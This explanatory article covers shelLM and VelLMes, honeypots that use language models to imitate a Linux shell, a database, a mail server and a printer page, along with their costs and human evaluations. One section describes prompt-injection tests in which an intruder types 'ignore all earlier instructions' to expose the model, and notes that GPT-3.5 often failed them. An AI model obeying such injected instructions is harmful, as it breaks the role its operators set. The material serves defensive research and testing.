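# shelLM and Sebastian Garcia's case for language models as defensive decoys

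## What is a generative honeypot, and what problem was shelLM meant to solve?

A honeypot is a decoy computer, service or account with no legitimate users, which a defender sets up to detect and watch anyone who interacts with it. shelLM is a honeypot that imitates the command line of a Linux machine. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes every reply the intruder reads. Decoys that work this way are called generative honeypots. Muris Sladić, Veronica Valeros, Carlos Catania and Sebastian Garcia published shelLM in 2023. Garcia heads the Stratosphere Laboratory at the Czech Technical University in Prague, where the work began, and has since argued that defenders can no longer do without AI.

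*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues' 2025 survey of honeypots that use language models, traces decoys back to at least the 1980s. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued its first guidance on deploying them only in September 2026, according to *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026). *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency defines a decoy broadly, as any system, account or piece of data that looks legitimate but exists to distract intruders, reveal them or gather intelligence about them.

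Suppose a company puts a machine called backup-02 on its internal network, and no employee or program uses it. One night somebody logs in with an accountant's password. Because the password is genuine, the login would look like thousands of others on a real file server, but on backup-02 it is reason enough to wake someone up. Katie Barnett, a security director, reasons the same way about a decoy account that no real user would open, in an interview for ITPro's *How to use cyber-deception in your security strategy*.

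The signal is this clean only inside a network. A decoy with a public Internet address gets visits all day from programs that try passwords on every machine they can find, so its owner learns almost nothing from one more visit.

### How much an intruder can do

A shell is a text interface in which a user types commands to a computer and reads the replies. Typing `ls`, for example, prints a list of files. SSH is the standard protocol for logging in to a shell on a remote computer. Administrators use it to run servers, and intruders who have guessed or stolen a password use it too, so an SSH login is a natural thing to fake.

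A low-interaction honeypot may only answer on a network port, show a login prompt and record the passwords that visitors try. It is safe to run but easy to recognize as fake. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real system. CESNET, which runs the Czech academic network, gives the example of a Microsoft Exchange 2019 mail server with a known security hole, ProxyLogon, left open. Because the server is real, nothing about it looks fake, but an intruder who takes it over can use it to attack other people. The operator therefore has to block its outgoing traffic and its look-ups of Internet addresses, and someone has to maintain and monitor it. According to Bridges and colleagues, honeypot designers have wanted for decades to combine the realism of a high-interaction honeypot with the low risk and effort of a low-interaction one.

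Medium-interaction honeypots are the usual compromise, and for SSH the usual choice is Cowrie, a free Python program that Michel Oosterhof maintains. Cowrie imitates a shell. When an intruder types `ls`, it prints the relevant part of a stored file list modelled on Debian 5.0, a Linux release from 2009. When the intruder types `cat /etc/passwd` to see the user accounts, it prints a stored text. Some simple commands always produce the same output. Cowrie also records the session for the operator to replay and keeps a copy of every file the intruder downloads or uploads, which is useful for collecting malware.

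The weak points follow from the design. Only a few of the files have anything in them. A command for which nobody has written a rule gets no believable answer. Every copy left at its default settings presents the same machine. (Cowrie can also pass the intruder on to a real or virtual computer behind it, and then it counts as high interaction, with the costs that go with that.)

### Why shell honeypots ended up watching bots

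Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2023) write in *LLM in the Shell* that honeypots could teach defenders how attackers behave once they are inside a machine, but that people use them mostly for telemetry and threat intelligence. The reasons they give are that most attacks from the Internet are automated and that a human attacker can easily tell a shell honeypot from a real computer. They think shell honeypots are easy to recognize because they allow few actions, have overly generic file systems, give hard-coded answers and generally lack complexity.

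Independent evidence supports both. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield (Cowrie) Honeypot Stats and When Sessions Disconnect* covers about three years of data from six honeypots, and much of the traffic was the same bots coming back. On recognition, Bridges and colleagues cite work by Morishita and others, who wrote 20 signatures for the default replies of open-source honeypots and used them to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the Internet. A later search by another group found over 21,000.

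Those counts support a slightly narrower claim than the one Sladić and colleagues make, because they cover honeypots whose owners never changed the defaults. The same survey cites experiments by Cabral and others in which new banners, file systems and network services made Cowrie significantly harder to detect. So part of the fault lies with operators, who would have to invent a convincing machine by hand, file by file, and mostly do not bother. A language model is attractive because it could spare them this work. In the first version of their paper, Sladić and colleagues contrast file systems that somebody must build manually with ones that a model makes up as the intruder asks for them.

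Most visitors to a honeypot at a public address will still be scripts, however realistic its file system is. Stratosphere Lab therefore wants to change where honeypots are used. According to its *Generative LLM Defending Honeypots Project*, they now serve mainly to collect indicators of attack on the Internet, and the researchers want to bring them back inside internal networks as an early warning system. Sladić and colleagues accordingly designed shelLM for use mainly in private networks, where they expect few attackers.

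Even there, the first login raises the alarm, however crude the decoy is. Realism can help defenders only after that, by wasting hours of the intruder's time and leaving a record of what they were looking for. The case for shelLM depends on those benefits being worth paying for.

### What a language model changes

A large language model is a program that takes some text, called the prompt, and computes a likely continuation one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word. In shelLM, the prompt starts with standing instructions, which Sladić and colleagues call the personality prompt, to behave as a particular Linux shell. The session so far comes next, followed by the command the intruder has just typed.

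The model keeps nothing between requests, so every prompt has to include everything the model should take into account. The context window limits how much text can fit. For the model behind the first shelLM, the limit was 16,000 tokens, or roughly 11,000 words of English. An intruder who prints many long files can fill that, and a honeypot that loses the beginning of the session may contradict what it showed earlier.

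Temperature controls how random a language model's output is. The model scores every candidate for the next token, and the software divides those scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Near 0, the model almost always picks the top candidate, so the same prompt tends to give the same output. Higher temperatures make less likely tokens more common. A shell should mostly be repeatable, since a real machine does not change its processor between two commands, and the researchers set shelLM's temperature to 0. Cowrie's developers have since added an experimental language-model mode with a default temperature of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 2, according to Cowrie's *Using the LLM Backend*.

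Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, in this case commands paired with good replies. The first shelLM relied on its prompt alone, but the version in the laboratory's later framework uses a fine-tuned model.

Language models suit honeypots because an intruder on an SSH connection sees only text, which the models can generate. If the intruder opens a folder that nobody thought to create, the model can invent its contents. The model doesn't execute commands, so a command to wipe the disk returns a few plausible lines of text, with no real disk to erase. This serves the long-standing goal of making a honeypot look like a real server while keeping it as safe as a fake one.

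It has only partly come true. Bridges and colleagues reviewed the known ways of recognising a honeypot and assessed how much a language model helps against each. A model improves the contents of the machine and the wording of its answers, the faults Sladić and colleagues had complained about. It cannot hide which network ports are open or the low-level quirks of the software that handles the connection, and it does not reproduce the timing of a live system. It also has no effect outside the decoy. If an intruder tells the decoy to fetch a file from a server they control, the model can print a convincing progress bar, but the intruder can check the server's log and see that no request arrived.

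Cowrie, the older tool, is ahead on this last point. It handles `wget`, the standard download command, and saves the downloaded file for the operator to inspect. Sladić and colleagues overstate the difference when they list `wget` among the commands that shelLM answers and honeypots such as Cowrie do not support.

### Where the idea came from

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and within weeks people were asking it to act as a computer. McKee and Noever (2023), of PeopleTec in Huntsville, Alabama, seem to have been the first to suggest using this as a decoy, in *Chatbots in a Honeypot World*. The idea of using ChatGPT this way was already circulating, and they cite a 2022 Reddit thread on its knowledge of Linux. They prompted it to "act as a Linux terminal", reply only with terminal output, and write no explanations. Their first command was `pwd`, which prints the user's current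 folder.

McKee and Noever tried ten tasks like these with the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. Some simply imitated Linux, Windows and Mac terminals. Others simulated an intruder's actions: installing remote-control software, changing the time stamp on a malicious file so that investigators overlook it, tampering with the table that matches network addresses to machines, and mapping the network to find the next target. They put the chatbot's memory at 8,000 tokens, or about 5,600 words, and estimated that an attacker could continue for hours before anyone had to reset it.

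This was a demonstration in which the researchers typed the commands themselves. They did not build a honeypot, involve outsiders or score the results. They identified the test that would matter, whether such a decoy delays an attacker on the way to something valuable, but left it to others.

In their survey, Bridges and colleagues call McKee and Noever "likely the first to propose" using chatbots in honeypots, and they name shelLM, in which a language model answers the commands of an SSH session, as the first implementation. It was first by only a small margin. Ragsdale and Boppana also published a shell honeypot built on OpenAI's GPT models in 2023, and the survey counts theirs as pioneering too. Many of the early groups worked at the same time without citing one another.

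According to the survey, shelLM gave the field as much a list of problems as a design. Its replies were slow, its context window could run out, and the randomness of its output led to errors. Much of the later work tries to fix these problems. Wang and colleagues, and separately Guan and colleagues, put a filter in front of the model. Wang's group sends simple commands to conventional software or stored answers, while Guan's group stops scanning scripts from reaching the model. Other teams moved on from shells to databases, company directories and websites. By October 2025, Bridges and colleagues could list sixteen works in a table.

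They conclude that the field has moved steadily from idea to prototype but has made only incremental progress in real deployments. They attribute much of the trouble to a "data desert". Researchers who put a honeypot on the Internet mostly catch crude scripts, for which a language model is more than is needed, and researchers who recruit people get small groups of testers who are too skilled for a simulation to fool for long. *Honeyval*, a 2026 proposal for testing web honeypots of this type, still found no unified evaluation framework in use.

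### Who did what, and when

Sladić is the first author of the shelLM paper, and the laboratory's project page credits the work to him as its student. Garcia, the last of the four authors, speaks for the laboratory and makes the larger argument about AI in defence. AIC's *Sebastián García*, his profile at the university's Artificial Intelligence Center, lists him as an assistant professor and head of the Stratosphere group, with a background in detecting malware and botnets from their network traffic.

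The four posted their paper in August 2023, and Sladić presented it as a poster that September at ESORICS, a European computer security conference in The Hague, as Stratosphere Lab's *LLM in the Shell* (2023) had announced. A revised version appeared in July 2024 at a workshop on active defence and deception in Vienna, and AIC reported that it won Sladić an award there. AIC also says he defended his master's thesis in June 2023, but the year was probably 2024, because the thesis, *Large Language Models as Defensive Honeypots*, already covers three decoys besides the Linux shell, and the laboratory's page for it dates from May 2024.

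Those extra decoys, which imitate a database, a mail server and a website, became the VelLMes framework, which Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2025) presented in *VelLMes* in June 2025. In July 2026 the Czech Technical University in Prague (2026) announced Decor, a project in which Sladić and Garcia are turning the separate decoys into a product for company networks.

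## How does shelLM imitate a Linux computer?

shelLM is a Python program that sits between a real SSH server and a language model on OpenAI's computers. When someone logs in, they get this program instead of a shell.

Suppose an intruder sees the line `jennifer@itcompany:~$`, as in the sessions that Sladić and colleagues reproduce, and types `cat notes.txt` to read a file. The program adds this command to the personality prompt and the session so far, then sends the whole text to the model. The first shelLM used GPT-3.5-turbo-16k and limited each answer to 800 tokens. The model writes contents for the file, followed by a new `jennifer@itcompany:~$`. The program shows this answer to the intruder and adds the command and answer to the session history. With the next command, it sends the personality prompt and the slightly longer history again.

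The fake computer exists only in that history. If the intruder now types `ls`, `notes.txt` should be in the list because the earlier exchange is part of the prompt. shelLM's temperature of 0 does less to keep the output consistent than one might expect, because the history grows between one `ls` and the next, which changes the prompt. The second list matches the first only if the model copies its earlier answer. The prompt includes an instruction to do this for most commands. Sladić and colleagues accept some variation, since a few commands give different output each time on a real machine with several users.

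### What the prompt contains

The personality prompt for the first version of shelLM was 2,138 tokens long, or roughly 1,500 words. It instructed the model to be precise and realistic, never to disclose how it works, and to think step by step, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. It also described how a Linux shell behaves and gave examples of the right output in certain situations. Sladić and colleagues explain that they repeated the instructions they considered most important several times to force the behaviour they wanted.

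Most of this counters the habits of a chatbot. If someone types a question in English, a chatbot answers it, but a real shell returns an error because the first word isn't a command. Models also tend to fill folders with bland names, and the laboratory lists "more creative file and directory names" among shelLM's features. In the later VelLMes version, the prompt ends with a sample opening line and an instruction to invent a different username and machine name. Two decoys with the same settings can then look like different machines, unlike Cowrie decoys left at their defaults.

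In its notes on the code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *shellm*, the laboratory responds to the objection that shelLM is just a wrapper around OpenAI's model by saying that the prompts are the core of the tool. It also mentions that the intruder cannot use `sudo`, the command for acting as administrator. Many real accounts lack that right too, so the refusal need not look odd.

### Memory between logins

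The program saves each session to a file and identifies the intruder by IP address and username. When the intruder logs in again with the same pair, the program adds the saved text to the new prompt, so a file created on Monday should still be there on Tuesday. VelLMes also marks where the earlier conversation ended and instructs the model to continue with the same directories, files and users. Sladić and colleagues note that many honeypots, including Cowrie, do not keep an intruder's changes between sessions.

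However, an intruder who returns from a different address finds no trace of their earlier activity, and an accomplice who logs in with the same password from another address finds no trace of it either. This matters less inside a company network than on the open Internet, because an intruder inside the network may well be working from a single compromised computer.

The context window is the other limit. Once the prompt and the room needed for an answer reach 16,000 tokens, the program deletes the history and restarts from the personality prompt, which erases every file the model has made up. Sladić and colleagues report that the window took a long time to fill and that this caused their testers no trouble. But the longest of the 12 test sessions came to 14,365 tokens in 44 minutes, so it seems that no tester reached the limit. An intruder who explored the machine for an afternoon could reach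 it, and shelLM is meant to attract such intruders.

### What the ordinary code does

A model that only writes text cannot do some things, such as close a connection. If an intruder types `exit`, the model can write a suitable farewell, but it would also answer the next line. The Python program therefore checks for `exit` and its equivalents, waits for the model's reply if one is needed, and closes the connection.

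shelLM also imitates the timing of a real computer's output. The command `ping` tests whether another computer is reachable, and it normally prints a new line about once a second. The language model produces all the lines in a single answer, so the program prints them one at a time with pauses. When something goes wrong, such as a failed request to OpenAI, the program writes the error message to a log file, where the intruder won't see it.

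Neither this code nor the model runs the intruder's commands, so there is no real shell to break out of. An intruder could still attack the SSH server and the Python program, which are real software on a real machine and need to be secured as usual.

The drawback of this safety is that the model has to guess any result a real computer would calculate. An intruder could create a small file, ask for its checksum (a long number computed from the contents) and compare the answer with the correct value calculated on their own machine. GPT-3.5 would be very unlikely to get the checksum right.

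### Slow answers and contradictory files

shelLM responds more slowly than a real shell, which answers `pwd` at once, because it has to send the prompt over the Internet and wait for the model to write a reply. Sladić and colleagues accept that the delay might give the decoy away, but they do not think it is conclusive evidence, since some small Internet-connected devices respond even more slowly. That argument is stronger for a decoy posing as a cheap camera than for `jennifer@itcompany`, which looks like an office computer.

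The researchers also found contradictions between files in `/proc` and `/etc`. On Linux, `/etc` holds settings, and `/proc` shows the running system's current state. A real machine's name, for example, is normally the same in both, because the system reads the setting when it starts. In shelLM, the model writes each file separately when the intruder asks for it, and nothing checks the files against each other.

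Sladić and colleagues suspect two causes, the token limit and the growing history. They cite 2023 research which found that language models use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. In shelLM's prompt, most of the information about the fake computer is in the middle. They later saw that as the history grew, the model also became more likely to lose track of parts of its instructions in the personality prompt.

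To address this problem, Sladić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the VelLMes version. The model had then already learned much of the wanted behaviour, so they could make the prompt much shorter, which they say reduced the forgetting. Fine-tuning doesn't help with facts about the fake machine, which still have to come from the history.

*SBASH* (Neukirchen, 2025) instead describes a framework that looks up real command output and adds it to the prompt. One stored example is a Debian machine's reply to `uname -a`, which prints the system's name and version. SBASH also executes some commands in a sandboxed file system, a walled-off area with contents prepared in advance. Real files can't contradict each other the way invented ones can, but the defender again has to make sure that nobody escapes the sandbox.

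### What a session costs

OpenAI charges for every token the model reads as well as for every token it writes. Since shelLM resends the whole history each time, the operator pays for the first command again with the second, the third and all later ones. If the personality prompt has *P* tokens and each exchange adds *t* tokens, then *n* commands require about

*nP* + *t* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens of input. The second term grows with the square of the number of commands, and in a long session it makes up most of the bill.

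If a session starts with the original prompt of 2,138 tokens and each command adds 550 more, it is just under 16,000 tokens long after 25 commands, but the operator has paid for about 218,000 tokens of input. Doubling the number of commands to 50, if the context window allowed it, would raise the total input to about 781,000 tokens, or 3.6 times as much.

This fits the estimate that Sladić and colleagues give for a session that fills the window: $0.658 for input and $0.042 for output, or $0.70 in all. At the price they quote, $0.003 per 1,000 input tokens, $0.658 pays for about 219,000 tokens. So 94% of the money goes on having the model read, mostly text it has read before. (The first version of the paper prints a price of $0.001, which cannot produce its own totals. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, confirms the higher figure.)

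The costs reported for individual testers don't show this growth. For ten of the 12, the input cost works out at almost exactly 4.4 cents per 1,000 tokens of session, whether the session was 3,963 tokens long or 14,365. Real bills would not be so uniform, so the researchers probably calculated these figures from an average. The more useful figure is the total of $5.29 for twelve sessions averaging 35 minutes, from which Sladić and colleagues estimate a cost of roughly $0.80 per hour of active use.

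They judge this affordable for a decoy in a private network, which seems right. They warn that someone could run up the bill on purpose, and recommend a spending limit on the account. The decoy would presumably stop answering once an intruder reached that limit. Deleting the history also helps to control costs, because the history sent with each command can never grow longer than the window. A newer model with a larger window would keep the fake machine consistent for longer, but the cost per command would also keep rising for longer.

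Prices have fallen a great deal since then. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, about 0.04 cents. Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate may not apply exactly to imitating a shell. Even if it were several times too high, an hour of shelLM at its 2023 quality would now cost no more than a few cents. A defender who wants the best current model will pay more.

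### Turning the shell into a database, a mail server or a printer

VelLMes, whose name combines Veles, a Slavic god, with LLM (large language model), reuses the same loop for other services. The operator starts the program with a configuration file that contains the personality prompt and specifies the type of decoy, the model, the temperature, the token limit and the files for history and logs. To imitate a database instead of a Linux machine, the operator mainly changes the prompt. The code also includes a web page where the operator can review shelLM sessions command by command, according to Ecosyste.ms' *VelLMes-AI-Deception Framework*.

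The first new decoy imitates MySQL, a common database system. Its prompt tells the model to act as the program where users type database commands, to reject invalid commands as that program would, and never to reply in sentences. The database should look like an IT company's. Sladić and colleagues say several times that the tables and names must not be generic, because they want intruders to find something worth their time.

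They chose POP3, a protocol for collecting e-mail, for the second because they thought intruders like to read other people's messages and may hope to find passwords there. The prompt gives the login steps in order and specifies detailed message headers. The third imitates the web page of an office printer, served over HTTP, the protocol of the web. An HTTP request usually takes up several lines, so the model must output nothing until the user enters an empty one.

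All three decoys imitate what a person would see when typing into a terminal by hand. The POP3 prompt has the model end each response with a `>` sign, which real POP3 servers do not send. The printer prompt has it write "Connection closed by foreign host", which the user's own program would display on a real connection. Ordinary MySQL software exchanges binary messages with the server, but this decoy produces the text that the client program would display. The paper says that the decoys offer full interaction, just as the real services do. That may be close to true for a curious human at a keyboard, but standard attack tools expect the exact protocol and would probably fail or detect the difference.

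### Testing the imitations automatically

A unit test is a small automatic check that one part of a program does what it should. It usually compares the output with a stored correct answer, which doesn't work when a model may word its answer differently each time. Sladić developed a version for language models in his thesis, and the VelLMes paper reports the results. Each test checks for a feature that any correct answer must have: certain text, a plausible length, or agreement between the replies to several commands.

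The shell has 12 tests and each of the other decoys has ten. The shell tests cover creating and changing files, moving between folders, invalid commands and prompt injection, which means input written to make a model follow the writer's instructions instead of its own. For example, an intruder might tell the shell to ignore all earlier instructions and name the model. A real shell would reply that the command `ignore` doesn't exist. The researchers ran every set twice, once as a single continuous session and once with a fresh session for each test.

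| Decoy | Model | Passed in one session | Passed in separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux shell (12 tests) | GPT-3.5 | 7 | 7 |
| | GPT-4 | 12 | 10 |
| | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 11 | 12 |
| MySQL (10 tests) | GPT-3.5 | 10 | 7 |
| | GPT-4 | 10 | 8 |
| POP3 (10 tests) | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| | GPT-4 | 5 | 5 |
| HTTP (10 tests) | GPT-3.5 | 7 | 5 |
| | GPT-4 | 9 | 4 |

Most of the shell tests that GPT-3.5 failed were prompt injections. This is about the worst way for a honeypot to fail, because an attacker can expose it with one line of English. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the problem and brought the cheaper model level with GPT-4. There were too few tests for the difference between 11 and 12 to be meaningful.

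The mail and web decoys did worse, and no model passed every test for either. GPT-4 was the stronger model in general, but it performed worse than GPT-3.5 on POP3. A stronger model therefore may not make a better decoy, and an operator would need to test again after switching models.

Every model except the fine-tuned one did at least as well in a continuous session as in separate ones, and often did better. Perhaps the earlier exchanges served as extra examples of the right format. This is consistent with the forgetting described above, since 10 or 12 short tests probably fill only a small part of the context window. The tests are also lenient, because a reply can pass if it contains the required text, even with something absurd next to it. Sladić and colleagues say the tests measure whether a model can generate suitable output, not whether anyone would believe it.

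These results are for 2023 models that OpenAI has since withdrawn. It shut down the model behind the first shelLM in September 2024 and set October 23, 2026 as the end date for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI says customers who still use its self-serve fine-tuning cannot start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. To repeat the laboratory's fine-tuning for shelLM, a defender would have to use a model from another provider or one that runs on their own hardware. In tests for his thesis, *Large Language Models as Defensive Honeypots*, Sladić found that the local models he tried did worse than the cloud ones, though that comparison dates from 2024.

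## How convincing were the decoys?

Sladić and colleagues first tested shelLM on people in 2023, when 12 participants judged its answers command by command. For the VelLMes paper, they gave 89 people either shelLM or a real computer and asked which it was. They also opened ten copies of shelLM to the Internet for five days in February 2025, but only the 89-person test measured whether people believed they were using a real computer.

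### Twelve people who knew it was a honeypot

Sladić and colleagues emailed each participant a username and password and told them that the machine was a honeypot. The participants typed whatever commands they liked and explained whether each command's output helped to give the honeypot away. Three Linux security experts then checked the same outputs. The researchers wanted to know whether the model's text looked like the output of a Linux shell, and they accepted that telling participants about the honeypot would introduce a small bias.

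| | Experts: correct | Experts: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant: looks right | 167 | 1 | 168 |
| Participant: gives it away | 17 | 41 | 58 |
| Total | 184 | 42 | 226 |

The experts found 184 of the 226 outputs correct, or 81%. Participants caught 41 of the 42 faulty ones. These are the test's most informative results, but the researchers do not present them this way, so readers have to work them out from the four counts.

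In the first version of the paper, Sladić and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0.92. This is how often participants and experts agreed, calculated as (167 + 41) / 226, so it counts the 41 faults that exposed shelLM in its favour. A honeypot that got every command wrong would score 1 if participants noticed every error. A participant who approved everything without reading it would have agreed with the experts 81% of the time.

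The revised version leads with 0.90 instead, which is the share of the outputs experts considered correct that participants also accepted (167 of 184). This excludes the 42 faulty outputs, so shelLM could have made twice as many mistakes and kept the same score. Participants accepted 168 of all 226 answers, or 74%, although Sladić and colleagues say the 0.90 means that people found the answers consistent with a Linux shell 90% of the time. Neither 0.92 nor 0.90 measures how often shelLM deceived people, because all the participants knew what they were logged in to.

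Participants and experts agreed, for example, that shelLM was wrong to return a syntax error for `w`, a command that lists who is logged in. The 17 disputed outputs are less clear-cut. One participant thought it suspicious that the user had no `.bashrc`, the settings file for bash, the most common Linux shell. The experts disagreed, because machines that use a different shell often lack the file. But the syntax error after `w` came from bash, on a machine with the same name, which supports the participant's suspicion. If the experts were too generous in a few such cases, the true share of correct outputs is a little below 81%.

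Sladić and colleagues also misinterpret one participant's results. They define a positive as an output that gives the honeypot away, but the rates in their table of individual results are consistent only if a positive is an output that looks real. Participant 9 has a "true negative rate" of 0.5, while everyone else has 1, and the researchers conclude that shelLM was only partly successful with this person. With the labels corrected, participant 9 received two faulty outputs and noticed one. The other was the only faulty output anyone missed in the test, so shelLM was most successful with this participant.

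The individual rates also show how often people met faults. Participant 1, for example, must have typed 14 commands and received 12 correct answers, five of which they rejected. The same reasoning works for all nine participants who made at least one error. Each of them received between one and seven faulty outputs in a session of 12 to 26 commands. The other three participants received 11 faulty outputs between them. At least ten of the 12 people therefore met a fault, in sessions that averaged 35 minutes.

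The mix of commands probably helped shelLM. Only 76 of the 226 commands were different, and common ones such as `ls` and `pwd` always gave the expected output. The survey by Bridges and colleagues describes a harder test by Weber and others. Five computer science graduate students judged more than 1,400 GPT-3.5 replies to 230 different basic commands and found only 52% convincing. GPT-3.5 had the most trouble with long and compound commands. The two tests also used different prompts and standards of judgement, so the choice of commands may not explain the whole gap between 52% and shelLM's 81%.

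According to the survey, the 12-person test showed that human experts often could not identify the simulated responses. That is true in the sense that the model wrote all 226 answers and participants accepted most of them. But when an answer was wrong, they almost always noticed. (The "experts" are also a little uncertain. The first version of the paper describes the participants as users with various levels of security expertise, and the revised version calls them cybersecurity experts.)

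Sladić and colleagues concluded that their test confirmed their hypothesis that people would find it hard to tell such a honeypot from a real system. The test could not confirm this, because it included no real system and nobody had to guess whether they were using one.

### Eighty-nine people who had to decide

The VelLMes experiment fixed both problems. Sladić and colleagues ran it during a university computer security class with online students around the world. A web page randomly connected each participant to either shelLM or a real machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Participants had to steal the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet without getting caught. The researchers warned them that the system might be a honeypot, but not that a language model might be behind it. At the end, the page hid the terminal so that participants couldn't check it again, then asked whether they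 thought the system was a honeypot, how confident they were and why.

| System | "Real" | "Honeypot" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| shelLM | 13 (30%) | 30 (70%) | 43 |
| Real Ubuntu | 16 (35%) | 30 (65%) | 46 |

While 70% of people thought shelLM was a decoy, 65% thought the same of a real Ubuntu computer, so most of the suspicion probably had little to do with the model's mistakes. In all, 30 people were right about shelLM and 16 were right about Ubuntu. Together, they gave 46 correct verdicts out of 89, or 52%, which is about what they would have got by tossing a coin.

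Any test of a decoy needs this kind of baseline. *Honeyval* includes one for AI attackers by measuring how often they mistake a real web application for a honeypot.

Ubuntu led shelLM by 4.6 percentage points. Because so few people took part, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts is wide, from about 15 points in shelLM's favour to 23 points in Ubuntu's. The researchers would have needed roughly 1,650 people for each system to detect a true gap of 4.6 points reliably.

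If some people in the shelLM group noticed a real fault and the rest answered just as the Ubuntu group did, the counts suggest that about 13% of the shelLM group noticed one. But the data are consistent with anything from nobody to about half the group, so the experiment did not establish whether people could tell shelLM from Ubuntu.

The reasons people gave are more informative than the totals. Those who took Ubuntu for a honeypot wrote "Many files with juicy names" and "The solution was too easy". These complaints are about the exercise and would apply to any computer filled with bait. People who recognised shelLM wrote "Some commands worked only sometimes" and "I didn't manage to set an alias" (a nickname for a command). One noticed that `ps`, which lists running programs, gave a partial answer. These look like failures of the imitation. Among those fooled by shelLM, one wrote "Tried many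 commands. Seemed normal." Sladić and colleagues quote only a few answers, so it is unclear how common each kind of complaint was.

Roughly 30% of participants in each group chose the middle of a five-point scale from "definitely real" to "definitely a honeypot", so many of the verdicts in the table came from people who did not know which it was.

The Ubuntu users who said "honeypot" were also arguably right. Their machine ran a real operating system, but it had no ordinary users and the researchers had set it up for strangers to attack, which fits the usual definition of a high-interaction honeypot. A server with years of real work on it would have been a fairer comparison, but few organisations would allow a class to break into one.

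Sladić's thesis, *Large Language Models as Defensive Honeypots*, contains the only direct comparison of shelLM and Cowrie with human participants. He randomly assigned 34 people to Ubuntu, Cowrie or shelLM and asked whether the system was a honeypot. shelLM did better than Cowrie and fooled almost 45% of the people who used it. If the groups were about equal, each had 11 or 12 people, so one different answer would change the result by eight or nine percentage points. The later figure of 30% came from a larger group and is the better estimate, at least for people who have been warned.

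A decoy can waste an intruder's time even if the intruder eventually recognizes it, but none of these figures measures how much time shelLM would waste. Sladić and colleagues report what the 89 participants believed at the end, but not how long they stayed or when they became suspicious.

### What a warning does to people

Sladić and colleagues blame the high rate of suspicion on the warning and on the setting, a class on computer security. They guess that without this bias, closer to 50% of participants would have thought the system they used was real, with Ubuntu ahead of shelLM because some of shelLM's answers were obviously wrong. The experiment had no group without a warning, and the researchers do not explain how they arrived at 50%. They acknowledge that their hypothesis would be hard to verify.

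There is good reason to think they are right about the direction. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the Tularosa Study, an experiment with 123 professional red teamers, people whom organisations pay to attack their own networks. Each spent a day attacking a copy of the same test network, which had 50 real machines. The researchers separately varied whether the network also contained 50 decoys and whether the participant had read that there might be deception on it. These decoys were far cruder than shelLM. They responded to scans like real machines, but every attack on them failed.

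Some participants who received the warning but faced no decoys blamed their failures on deception that did not exist. One reported that "this network was filled with deception" and that they had spent most of the day on false trails. These are individual remarks, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the warning alone. Only one participant who faced decoys correctly identified any. That person, who had also read the warning, mistook several real machines for decoys and wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

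An earlier case study, described in Ferguson-Walter's *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022), followed a three-person red team through four rounds of attacks on a working research network. In the first round, the team did not know about the decoys and blamed failed attacks on their own typing or on unreliable tools. They aimed 83% of their exploits at decoys, which made up 19% of the machines. In the third round, the researchers told the team that there were decoys when there were none. The team labelled some real machines as decoys with great confidence and never concluded that the network had none.

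Participants in the 12-person test knew they were using a honeypot and treated a syntax error after `w` as proof. An intruder who hadn't been told might assume they had mistyped the command and carry on. The 41 faults that participants caught therefore probably overstate how often someone who wasn't looking for faults would recognize shelLM as a honeypot.

However, removing the warning would not necessarily make shelLM look better compared with a real machine. In the 89-person test, the warning made people suspicious of everything, which may have hidden a real difference. Without it, most people would presumably trust Ubuntu, while shelLM's errors would still make some people suspicious. Both systems could score higher and the gap between them could grow, which is consistent with the guess that Ubuntu would come out ahead.

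General suspicion among attackers can help a defender. In the Tularosa Study, participants who faced decoys and knew there might be deception made the least progress by most measures. Ferguson-Walter reports that on average they targeted twice as many decoys as people who faced decoys without a warning. They also set off the first decoy alert sooner, after about 12 minutes instead of 21. A company might therefore benefit from making it known that its network contains decoys. But a researcher measuring how good an imitation is must keep that suspicion from affecting the results.

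After the 12-person test, Sladić and colleagues planned experiments in which participants would not know that the aim was to recognise honeypots, so that they could see how suspicion grew. Participants in the 89-person test were still told the aim. According to Bridges and colleagues, Johnson and others ran a test without this warning. Four security professionals attacked a real Ubuntu server and a shell honeypot built on GPT-4o, without knowing that either might be a decoy, and then rated both. They found the honeypot realistic, but four people are too few to estimate how often it would fool attackers.

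Even researchers who give participants no warning have to ask them about honeypots at some point, and the question may make participants suspect one. Sladić and colleagues see no easy way to avoid this. Records of what people do, such as when they stop exploring or start testing the machine, would be less affected by the question.

### Ten servers on the open Internet

In February 2025, Sladić and colleagues tested shelLM on real intruders, who had no instructions from a researcher. They rented ten identical cloud servers in Frankfurt, ran shelLM on the standard SSH port and accepted only one login, with "admin" as both username and password. Over five days they recorded 2,825 sessions. shelLM rejected connections that sent a command without opening an interactive session, and only 151 sessions, about 5%, were interactive enough to analyse.

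| Visitor | Sessions | Commands | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of the Mirai botnet | 21 | 147 | 98.6% |
| Program attacking Oracle systems | 46 | 46 | 97.8% |
| Program uploading an unknown file | 83 | 83 | 100% |
| Human | 1 | 7 | 85.7% |

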